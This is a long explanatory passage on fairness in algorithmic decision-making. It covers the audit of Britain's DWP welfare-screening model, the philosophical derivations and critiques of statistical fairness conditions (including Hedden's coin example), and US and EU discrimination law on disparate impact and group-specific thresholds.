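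Chance may also have contributed, because the pilot was small. If the model had wrongly flagged 100 of 800 men and 122 of 800 women, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but a gap at least that large would arise about one time in nine even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cause of the decline in performance is hard to identify. The evidence does not support the common view that Smart Check failed because its designers picked the wrong definition of fairness.

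### Britain's welfare checks

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to screen requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed the benefit Universal Credit. Staff review the requests that the model rates as high-risk, mixed with others chosen at random, without seeing the rating. The department's own audit, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers the year to March 2025. It compares groups by selection rate (how often the model refers people for review) and precision (how often staff then refuse the request, which the audit counts as a correct referral). It does not report false positive rates.

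| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

An audit of precision can miss differences in how often honest people are reviewed. Referrals were about equally reliable for UK and non-UK nationals, but if fraud is rare in both groups, honest non-UK nationals were about 2.3 times as likely as honest UK nationals to face a review. The IMA (2026), a public body that monitors the rights of European citizens in Britain, received assurances that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. Smart Check did not use nationality either.

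The department considers it a good sign when both figures in a row are above 1 or both are below 1, so it was satisfied with the results for couples and for people who reported an illness. The results for couples show why this is a poor test. Referrals of couples were correct only a quarter as often as referrals of single claimants, which suggests that the model may refer couples on much weaker evidence. If more than about 21% of the referrals of single claimants were correct, couples were more likely to face a mistaken referral, even though the model referred them less often.

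The department judged concern about discrimination to be minimal but promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. A referral is a fairly light burden, since it delays an honest claimant's payment by a median of one day. The savings are also modest. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the DWP estimated that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff refused.

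Age was the only legally protected characteristic that the department could test, because too few of the people referred had answered its equality questions. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that Amnesty International told Parliament the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. The department already sends a random sample of low-risk requests to staff, and with a large enough sample it could estimate the false positive rate for each group, at least by age and nationality.

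The department is now testing AI on a more intrusive check, the Targeted Case Review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that a model is helping to choose which existing claims to review. The department has promised that staff will make all the decisions, but researchers have warned that some claimants may be at a disadvantage. Having staff decide the outcome of a review may prevent a claimant from wrongly losing benefit, but the claimant still goes through the stress of being reviewed.

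Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a review can also find that the department has been paying someone too little. Underpaid claimants may welcome being selected, and the department should check that the model selects the same share of them in each group. It should compare rates of needless review across groups among claimants who already receive the right amount.

Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked the department in October 2026 how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and for the rates by protected characteristic. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and it gave no rates for any group. To find out whether the new model burdens some correctly paid claimants more than others, the department would have to review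 a random sample of claims as well as those the model flags, and collect equality data from far more claimants than it does now.

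## Defending the choice on moral grounds

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. A critic could ask why the burden should be even among all applicants rather than among honest ones. To answer, an official has to take a position on what the decision gives people and who has a claim to it. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked out which fairness conditions different positions lead to.

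### Fair equality of chances

*Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) distinguishes between just outcomes and fair procedures. An outcome is just if people get what they should, which may depend on need in a welfare programme and on the quality of the work in an exam. A system that relies on predictions will sometimes produce unjust outcomes. The system is also unfair if people with equal claims have different prospects depending on their social group.

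To apply this principle, which they call fair equality of chances, someone has to name the groups to compare, the benefit or harm that the decision distributes (U), and the "justifier" (J), which is whatever justifies giving some people more of the benefit than others. The principle then requires, for every value j of the justifier and any two groups a and b,

E(U | J = j, A = a) = E(U | J = j, A = b),

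where E stands for the expected, or average, amount. If the running example is a grant programme and need is the justifier, the system passes, because people in need have an 80% chance of a grant in both groups and people not in need have a 20% chance. If nothing justifies unequal shares, it fails, at 50% and 35%.

Loi and colleagues leave the choice of justifier to theories of justice, so people who disagree about whether need or merit matters can still accept their principle.

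In an example adapted from Long, a teacher grades 303 papers by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students, and each paper truly deserves either an A or a B.

| | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 102 | 201 |
| – graded A | 2 | 200 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 201 | 102 |
| – graded A | 1 | 100 |
| Share of A grades that are correct | 67% | 67% |
| Share of B grades that are correct | 67% | 67% |

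The grades are equally reliable for both religions, so they satisfy sufficiency, the stronger form of precision parity that also covers the people rejected. But a Buddhist student who writes an A paper has a 2% chance of getting an A, while a Muslim student who writes one has a chance of over 99%. The grades therefore violate separation, also called equalized odds. If the quality of the paper is what justifies a better grade, fair equality of chances requires separation, and this teacher is grossly unfair.

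### Deriving the conditions

*Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (Baumann and Heitz, 2022) extends the principle to cover more conditions. The derivation is simple because D and Y are each 0 or 1, so their expected values are probabilities. If the benefit is being selected and nothing justifies unequal shares, the formula becomes P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b), which is selection-rate parity. Other views of what the benefit is, or of what justifies unequal shares, give other conditions.

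| Benefit | Justifier | Resulting condition |
|---|---|---|
| Being selected (D) | None | Selection-rate parity |
| Being selected (D) | A legitimate feature | Conditional parity |
| Being selected (D) | The recorded outcome (Y) | Separation |
| The recorded outcome (Y) | Being selected (D) | Sufficiency |

Sometimes only one value of the justifier matters morally. A lender may think that people who would repay have a claim to a loan, and that inequality among people who would default is not unjust. Separation then reduces to balance among actual positives. Similarly, sufficiency reduces to precision parity if only the people selected matter.

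Baumann and Heitz apply the method to bail, using ProPublica's data. They treat release as the benefit and whether the defendant would reoffend as the justifier, and they judge that unfairness arises only when a court detains people who would not reoffend. They therefore choose balance among actual negatives. With a single cut-off of 0.50 for the predicted risk, the false positive rate was 35% for Black defendants and 21% for white defendants. Using cut-offs of 0.51 for Black defendants and 0.44 for white defendants brought both rates to 30%, while accuracy fell only from 66.8% to 66.2%.

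Accuracy fell only slightly, but the court achieved equality largely by detaining more harmless white defendants. The share of harmless defendants detained rose by nine points among white defendants and fell by five among Black defendants. Anyone who cares how many harmless people are detained, and not only whether the rates are equal, needs a further premise to defend this choice.

### A table of benefits for a loan

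Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) add that premise in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*. The official chooses the groups and decides who has equal claims, but also puts a value on each combination of decision and outcome and chooses a "pattern of justice" that determines which distributions are acceptable.

Suppose the running example is a lending programme, and the bank estimates the effects on applicants as follows. The units are arbitrary.

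| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Receives a loan | +5 | −5 |
| Is refused | 0 | 0 |

In Group A, 400 of 1,000 members gain 5 each from a loan and 100 lose 5 each, so the average benefit across the group is 1.5. In Group B, also with 1,000 members, 200 gain 5 each and 150 lose 5 each, so the average is 0.25. Selection-rate parity compares the shares that receive loans, 50% and 35%. This treats every loan as worth 1 to the borrower, even one that ends in default, and so understates the difference between the groups.

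If only people who would repay have a claim, the average benefit is 4 in each group, because 80% of them receive a loan worth 5. Equal recall gives equal benefits here, and would do so whatever the value of a repaid loan, as long as it was the same in both groups. Baumann and colleagues prove that the standard conditions match equal average benefits under assumptions of this kind. For precision parity to match, for example, each outcome among the people selected must have the same value in every group.

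The assumption often fails. Suppose that when the bank refuses creditworthy applicants, those from Group A can borrow elsewhere at no cost, while those from Group B have to use an expensive lender and lose 5 each. With recall at 80% in both groups, the average benefit among creditworthy applicants is still 4 in Group A but only 3 in Group B. To equalise the benefits, the bank would have to raise recall in Group B to 90%. An auditor who looked only at recall would then report a bias in favour of Group B.

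### Equality, the worst off, or a minimum for all

All the standard conditions require equality, but theories of justice offer other patterns. The bank could compare four policies, starting with its current one, using the first benefit table and treating everyone as having an equal claim.

| Policy | Loans in Group A: repaid, defaulted | Loans in Group B: repaid, defaulted | Average benefit, Group A | Average benefit, Group B |
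|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 400, 100 | 200, 150 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| Equal selection rates | 400, 100 | 230, 270 | 1.50 | −0.20 |
| Stricter cut-off for Group B | 400, 100 | 180, 60 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| Equal average benefits | 150, 30 | 180, 60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Equal selection rates leave Group B worse off than if the bank had lent them nothing. Strict egalitarianism favours the last policy, which takes loans away from Group A without helping anyone in Group B. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

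Under **maximin**, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous, the best policy is the one whose worst-off group does best. This rules out the first two policies but leaves the last two tied, since Group B gets 0.60 under both. Under **prioritarianism**, a policy's score is the sum of the groups' benefits, with extra weight for the worse-off group. If Group B's benefit counts double, the stricter cut-off scores 2.7 and equal benefits 1.8, so the bank should choose the stricter cut-off. **Sufficientarianism** requires only that every group reach some minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, the last two policies are both acceptable.

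The stricter cut-off spares 90 members of Group B a default, but 20 members who would have repaid lose their loans. If only creditworthy applicants have a claim, the policy harms Group B, because its average benefit among those applicants falls from 4 to 3.6. The bank has to decide whether it owes people protection from loans they can't repay, and it cannot settle that by measuring benefits more precisely.

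Baumann and colleagues give a medical example in which equal selection rates hurt both groups. A new drug cures cancer but gives some patients serious side effects. Over a year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life, a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8, and a treated patient without them loses nothing. Treatment is worthwhile only for patients with at least a 50% chance of avoiding side effects. Because the clinical trials did not use a representative selection of subjects, patients from a minority group are much more likely to suffer side effects, and fewer of them reach that level. To equalise treatment rates, the hospital would have to treat minority patients who can expect to be worse off with the drug and refuse majority patients who would benefit.

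The method's weakness is that someone must supply the numbers. Few agencies know how much an investigation harms an honest claimant, and the harm varies from one claimant to another. Averages can also hide large differences within a group. Some theories of justice, such as Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, which judges a distribution by how people came to own what they have, do not fit the framework at all. Still, an agency that writes down rough values at least gives its critics something specific to dispute.

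### What the conditions assume about desert

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) connects the conditions to theories of equal opportunity. These theories distinguish a person's circumstances, such as sex or family background, from their "effort", which here means everything society may hold them accountable for. A person's advantage is the difference between what they receive and what their effort merits.

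On Rawls's view of equal opportunity, people with the same talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects whatever their background. Luck egalitarians point out that circumstances also affect effort, so the economist John Roemer proposed comparing people by their rank within their own group. Suppose there are two women, Alice with five years of education and Anna with three, and two men, Bob with five and Ben with seven. A Rawlsian employer gives Alice and Bob the same prospects. A luck egalitarian gives Alice the same prospects as Ben, because each is the more educated member of their group. The Texas plan that admits the top tenth of students from each school works in a similar way.

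In Heidari and colleagues' mapping, selection-rate parity follows from Rawls's view if everyone deserves the same, and separation follows if the recorded outcome shows what each person deserves. The second premise is doubtful when past injustice has affected the record. Equal accuracy requires the stranger premise that every error is the same kind of advantage, so that an employee the system overpays counts the same as one it underpays.

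They derive sufficiency from the luck-egalitarian view by assuming that the system's prediction shows what a person deserves and that the recorded outcome is the benefit. They offer a case where these odd-sounding assumptions might be reasonable. Students on an online course may take a hard oral exam in any month, but those who fail must wait a year to try again. A system uses each student's study habits to predict whether they would pass. Passing is the benefit, and students are responsible for how they have studied, so students with a favourable prediction should pass equally often whatever their race.

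Drunk-driving law makes the case for the first assumption alone easier to see. It punishes drivers for the risk they take, even though only some cause an accident. But a driver chooses to drink, while a defendant's risk score may depend on where the police patrol or whether a parent went to prison. Few of the decisions to which agencies apply precision parity resemble the exam.

The link with luck egalitarianism is also weaker than the mapping implies. A yes-or-no prediction leaves only two ranks, so the derivation depends mainly on treating the prediction as a measure of desert. If a university instead ranked applicants by qualifications within each group and treated equal ranks equally, it would admit the same share of each group, which is selection-rate parity. This would reduce the effect of bad schools, whereas precision parity would preserve it.

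Heidari and colleagues conclude that the impossibility theorems reflect a conflict between moral assumptions. If they are right, an official who has decided that actual need justifies a grant has no reason to regret violating sufficiency, because sufficiency rests on a different view of what people deserve. The theorems are more troubling for someone who thinks both views are partly right.

### When maximising welfare leads to parity

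Chen and colleagues look for the policy that produces the most social welfare, rather than starting from claims, and then check which fairness conditions it satisfies. In their measure of welfare, a higher α gives more weight to people who are worse off. They assume that the disadvantaged group starts with lower welfare, that the gains from selection are spread evenly over a range in each group, and that the system first selects the people who gain most.

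In one scenario, disadvantaged applicants gain somewhat less on average from a job interview because employers are less likely to hire them. If employers interview 60% of applicants, the best policy has equal selection rates at α = 0.83. At α = 1, a common benchmark in this field, employers would interview a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of the other group. In this case, equal selection rates reflect only a modest concern for people who are worse off.

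The result changes when selection can harm people. In a mortgage scenario, a third of the disadvantaged group would be harmed by a loan, perhaps because they would default and face eviction. The best policy never lends to these people, however high α is. If the bank must approve 80% of all applicants, no value of α leads to equal selection rates.

Chen and colleagues find less support for the other conditions. When a system selects as many people as are qualified, the best policy has equal recall only if it selects exactly the qualified people, so requiring equal recall adds nothing beyond requiring accurate selection. When places are scarcer, maximizing welfare can lead to equal recall, usually at a lower α than for equal selection rates. An auditor learns little from precision parity in that situation, because everyone selected is qualified and precision is 100% in both groups.

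This last finding assumes that the system ranks people correctly within each group. In the running example, 43% of the people selected from Group B are actual negatives, so precision is far from 100% and the comparison is informative. It is safer to conclude more generally that a concern for welfare supports parity only for particular benefits, numbers of places and values of α. An official who defends parity on these grounds should state all three.

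### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden doubts an assumption behind the approaches so far, that some statistical condition is right for each kind of decision. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he considers eleven conditions and argues that fair predictions can violate all of them except calibration within groups.

In his example, each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm predicts who is a "heads person", meaning someone whose coin will land heads. It uses the labeled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

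Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are as follows.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads people) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
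| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Average score of heads people | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails people | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The argument has four steps:

1. If a condition is necessary for fairness, every fair algorithm satisfies it.
2. The coin algorithm is perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms, uses only the relevant fact about each person, and predicts as well as anything could.
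3. It violates ten of the eleven conditions, including selection-rate parity, equal recall, equal false positive rates and precision parity.
4. Those ten conditions are therefore not necessary for fairness.

The failures arise because the coins in room B are harder to predict. The impossibility theorems do not explain them, since the rooms have equal base rates. Hedden is relying on the problem of inframarginality, as Long did, but uses it against more conditions.

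Calibration still holds, since 75% of the people who score 0.75 are heads people, and so on for every score. Hedden also defends calibration on independent grounds. If the same score meant a higher probability in one group than in another, a user who relied on it would in effect be treating the groups differently. He does not claim that a calibrated algorithm must be fair, and he accepts that violating the other conditions may be evidence of unfairness. For instance, unequal false positive rates might lead an auditor to discover that a model relies on a proxy for race.

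Calibration can require an algorithm to use group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. The algorithm can give calibrated scores only by using each person's room. In that case, Hedden would be inclined to drop the rule that an algorithm must ignore group membership.

### Replies to Hedden

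In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) accept the example but deny that it settles the matter for real systems. Someone can find a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it thousands of times. A court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times, so it estimates risk from other people's records. Doing so may violate the defendant's claim to be treated as an individual, whereas reading a coin's label violates no such claim. Predictions based on other people's records may therefore have to meet further conditions to be fair.

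They compare Hedden's argument to a claim about whales. A healthy red whale of one species proves that not all whales need to be blue to be healthy, but whales of another species might still need to be. In a summary with the same title, Hertweck (2023) adds that stronger reasons, such as preventing greater harm, can outweigh the claim to be treated as an individual, but that the resulting predictions must still be fair.

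This reply leaves the question open but doesn't show that any of the conditions is necessary. Hedden anticipates part of it by imagining an algorithm that predicts reoffending or default from ordinary features, where the people it scores are assigned to two rooms at random. The algorithm could violate the same ten conditions without treating anyone unfairly because of their room. But he assumes that each score is the person's true probability. Models trained on other people's records seldom achieve this, and the difference between people and coins matters most when they don't.

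Loi and colleagues object that the rooms in Hedden's example are not socially significant groups, so the example cannot refute the claim that error rates must be equal between races. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room, has been a basis of oppression and affects people's features and behaviour, but replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a condition is not necessary for fairness in general.

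He is right about the general claim, but few people who audit courts or banks need it. They need a claim about race or sex, and a reason why a pattern that is harmless between rooms would be wrong between races or sexes. One plausible reason is that past discrimination may have produced the features the score relies on. Another is that the same people may face similar errors from landlords, lenders and the police, whereas an error in room B doesn't affect the visitor after they leave.

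Calibration is open to objections too, because everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women score 0.6, and 60 of each reoffend. The score is calibrated by sex. But if 40 of the 50 younger women reoffend and only 20 of the 50 older ones do, the score understates the risk from younger women and overstates the risk from older ones. Checking calibration by age as well as sex would reveal this, but the same problem could arise with some other trait, and only perfect prediction is calibrated for every possible group. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

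Hedden's argument is strongest against an auditor who treats a failed test as proof of unfairness, and weaker against an official who chose balance among actual negatives because investigations burden honest people. The official is defending a way to distribute burdens, while Hedden is mainly concerned with predictions. He does suggest that the coin example would still be fair if people won or lost money depending on their scores, but detaining someone who has done nothing wrong is different from running a lottery that nobody has a claim to win.

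### Separate standards for predictions and allocations

Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, argues that the search for a single fairness condition was a mistake. An automated decision has two stages. In lending, for example, a model first uses facts such as income and repayment history to estimate the probability that an applicant will default. A decision rule then combines that probability with the value of each possible result to choose whether to lend. Predictions are meant to be accurate and decisions to produce good results, so the two can be unfair in different ways. Predictions are unfair if they contain systematic errors about a group. Decisions allocate a good, so they are unfair if they violate the principles of distributive justice that apply to that good.

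This helps with the earlier dispute between Long and Hellman about false positive rates. In the example of Groups C and D, the agency's predictions were exact and therefore fair, yet it investigated honest claimants in Group C at three times the rate of those in Group D. Whether that burden is shared acceptably is a question about allocation, and the agency could address it without changing the model, for instance by compensating the honest claimants it investigates.

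Hedden draws a similar practical conclusion and compares the problem to charging drivers who enter a city at rush hour. The charge reduces traffic but costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. The city might do better to charge everyone and cut income tax for low earners than to exempt poorer drivers. Similarly, a court or bank could leave an accurate algorithm unchanged and use different cut-offs for different groups, or a government could address the disadvantages that raise some people's risk.

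Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024) would go further than Beigang. In *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, they hold that a fair prediction model is not enough, because fairness concerns the effects of decisions on people's lives. Hedden, by contrast, thinks a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it, as when a guest at a club assumes a Black man is a member of staff because most of the Black men there are staff. This disagreement matters less for agencies, since they nearly always make predictions to act on them.

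Even after dividing the process into stages, we still have to decide which groups to compare at each stage. Beigang proposes a separate case in which an algorithm is biased against young people, and one ethnic group has a higher false positive rate only because more of its members are young. Beigang considers the algorithm fair to the ethnic group. Loi and colleagues disagree, arguing that its members still bear more of the errors, whatever the cause. Their view better protects the people affected, but Beigang's leads to the right fix, which is to remove the bias against the young.

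Separate standards for the two stages can also miss an earlier mistake in choosing what to predict. The American health-care algorithm predicted costs instead of illness, and neither accurate cost predictions nor a fair rule for allocating places would have corrected that. An agency therefore has to justify its choice of target as well as its model and its decision rule.

Abebe and Kasy (2021), in *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, ask who has the power to choose an algorithm's objective. They also criticise the leading definitions of fairness because these permit any inequality that "merit" appears to justify, cover only treatment within the algorithm, and leave out inequality within groups. They propose measuring how introducing an algorithm changes overall inequality. Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with a model that satisfies separation between women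 and men but moves most loans from poorer to richer applicants of both sexes. Women and men who would repay have equal chances of a loan, but the gap between rich and poor grows.

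## What the law measures and what it forbids

An official may have a good moral case for a fairness condition but be unable to adopt it lawfully. Discrimination law determines which differences between groups count as evidence of discrimination, and it also limits what a decision-maker may do to remove them. In the United States, a measure that removes such a difference may itself be illegal.

### Two kinds of discrimination

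Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes two forms of such discrimination. **Disparate treatment** is intentionally treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. **Disparate impact** is using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others, which can be unlawful even if nobody intended it.

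The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company had required workers to have a high-school education or pass an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black people disproportionately, and neither had much to do with performance in the job. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, sets out the three steps of a claim:

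1. The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

European Union law makes a similar distinction. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

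The US Constitution offers less protection than Title VII. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law is not unconstitutional merely because it affects one race more than another. The gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found in COMPAS would therefore not be enough for a constitutional claim. A defendant would also have to prove a discriminatory purpose.

### The first test compares selection rates

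In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the **four-fifths rule**. If a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the rate for the most-selected group, the agencies will generally regard the difference as evidence of disparate impact. Suppose the running example is a hiring tool:

35% ÷ 50% = 0.70.

The tool fails the test, even though it satisfies equalized odds exactly. For it to pass, the employer would have to select at least 400 people from Group B instead of 350, or at most 437 from Group A instead of 500.

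Failing the test does not make the tool illegal, because the employer can still defend it at the second step, where the recorded outcome matters. The tool selects 80% of the people who would do the job well and 20% of the others, which is good evidence that it is job-related. Under the Guidelines, an employer can validate a hiring test by showing that it predicts important elements of people's work. But an employer, like a bank, usually has outcomes only for the people it accepted.

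The Guidelines also describe a test as potentially unfair if one group scores lower and the difference in scores does not reflect a difference in job performance. This standard is closer to the fairness conditions that use the recorded outcome, but it does not require equal recall or equal false positive rates.

The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. An employer that hires three of ten men and two of ten women has a ratio of 0.67, which could easily be due to chance. A large employer with a ratio of 0.85 may have a difference too big to be due to chance. The Guidelines allow for both situations.

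The comparison also depends on the pool, as it does in admissions. In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most people in the cannery jobs were not white, while most people in the better jobs were white. The Supreme Court rejected this comparison and asked instead how many qualified people of each race were available for the better jobs, and which practice had kept them out.

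The rule works badly when selection is a burden, such as an investigation. The equivalent test would then compare the shares of people not investigated. Suppose an agency investigates 2% of one group and 1% of another. The shares not investigated are 98% and 99%, so the ratio is 0.99, even though members of the first group are twice as likely to be investigated.

EU law sets no fixed ratio for indirect discrimination. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered a British rule that required two years in a job before an employee could claim unfair dismissal. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, a ratio of 0.89. The court said this gap did not appear large enough to suggest indirect discrimination, but that a smaller gap that persisted for a long time could count as evidence of it.

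A measured gap therefore starts a legal inquiry but does not settle it. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* describes a report that the computer scientist Hilde Weerts wrote for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Weerts concludes that fairness metrics can show how many more men than women a hiring algorithm selects, but not whether there is a good reason for the difference or which population is the right comparison. She also warns against simply adding equal selection as a constraint, because there are countless ways to meet it and many would not serve its purpose.

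### New York City's impact ratio

New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain automated hiring tools for bias each year, and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor must calculate an **impact ratio** for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group.

For Group B this is again 0.70. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

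When a tool scores applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can understate the gap in selection rates when an employer uses the scores to choose people. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 55% of the men and 45% of the women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If the scores of each sex follow bell curves of the same width and the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, it will interview about 6.3% of the men and 3.7% of the women, a ratio of 0.59.

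The city's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.70, although a rejected applicant could cite the published ratio in a discrimination claim. The audit doesn't use the recorded outcome, so it cannot show whether good candidates in each group have the same chance of being selected.

### Whether group-specific thresholds are lawful

For hiring and promotion in the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A model that scores job applicants probably counts as such a test. If so, an employer cannot lower the cut-off for one race or sex, whether it wants equal selection rates, equal recall or anything else.

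*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) extended this reasoning to an employer that discarded a test altogether. New Haven, Connecticut, used exams to choose firefighters for promotion. On the captains' exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates. The ratio was 0.59, so the city feared a disparate-impact claim and threw out the results. Firefighters who had done well sued.

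The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters, five to four. It held that discarding the exam results because of race was disparate treatment, which the city could justify only with a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact. Showing that the results failed the four-fifths rule was far from enough, because the city also needed evidence that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally good alternative.

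The majority allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. This suggests that a developer has more freedom while building a model than after seeing how a particular group of applicants scored. The court did not decide whether even a strong basis in evidence would satisfy the Constitution, or whether fear of a disparate-impact claim could ever justify discriminatory treatment under it.

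In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. It objected that the universities' aims were too vague to measure, their racial categories were arbitrary and their programmes had no end point. Black enrolment has since fallen at many selective colleges. A university that gave one race a lower cut-off to equalise selection rates would almost certainly lose under this ruling, even if Dworkin's moral argument is persuasive.

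Under the ruling, universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, as long as they judge the applicant as an individual. The case did not concern preferences by sex or family income. The court did not decide whether military academies may consider race, or whether a university may adopt a race-neutral policy, such as a percentage plan, partly to change its racial make-up. In 2024, the court declined to hear a challenge to such a policy at a selective Virginia high school, over a dissent by Justice Samuel Alito.

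The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. If courts agreed, a developer could be liable for reweighting training data to narrow a racial gap, even if the same cut-off applied to everyone. This view is hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate-impact claim, which the opinion keeps. Under that step, an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective practice with less disparate impact, so it must be free to adopt that practice.

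Government programmes outside employment face **strict scrutiny** when they classify people by race, which means they need a compelling purpose and must use race no more than that purpose requires. Researchers offered the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office a method that takes a different number of people from each racial group, and it would have to pass this test. It would be more likely to pass if the office were remedying specific, proven discrimination than if it cited general inequality. A city that compared richer and poorer neighbourhoods, as the San Jose study did, would not face strict scrutiny, because income is not a suspect classification. Neither *Ricci* nor the Harvard ruling prevents an auditor from calculating recall by race, because measurement alone does not change anyone's decision.

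In the EU, using a different cut-off for each sex or ethnic group is direct discrimination unless it qualifies as positive action. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court of Justice accepted a preference for women over equally qualified men, provided that the employer considered each candidate's circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that could favour a less qualified candidate. A lower cut-off for one group looks like the rule in *Abrahamsson*. If a score systematically understated women's ability, an employer could argue that women with slightly lower scores were equally qualified. But it would need good evidence, and correcting the score would be safer.

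### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, telling federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. It will no longer bring disparate-impact cases under Title VI, according to the National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability Title VI Enforcement*.

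The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion followed on 9 June 2026. It calls the existing guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, unconstitutional because they press employers to make decisions by race. It would also make each step of a claim harder to win:

- The person complaining must prove that the particular practice, and not some outside factor, caused the gap.
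- Employers need only a rational business reason. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
- An alternative must work just as well for the employer, including in cost.

Under these standards, the employer in the running example would win easily, as would many employers whose tools predict much less well.

Former EEOC leaders have disputed the opinion, arguing that it relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined and ignores how the majority resolved the conflict between the two kinds of discrimination, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They are right that the majority left both parts of Title VII in force. But the majority resolved the conflict only under the statute, so the constitutional question the opinion raises is real.

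The EEOC has since withdrawn much of its guidance. On 29 June 2026, it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Employers can no longer defend a preference by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026). In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). Its advice on measuring disparate impact in AI hiring tools is no longer on its website, according to the National Law Review.

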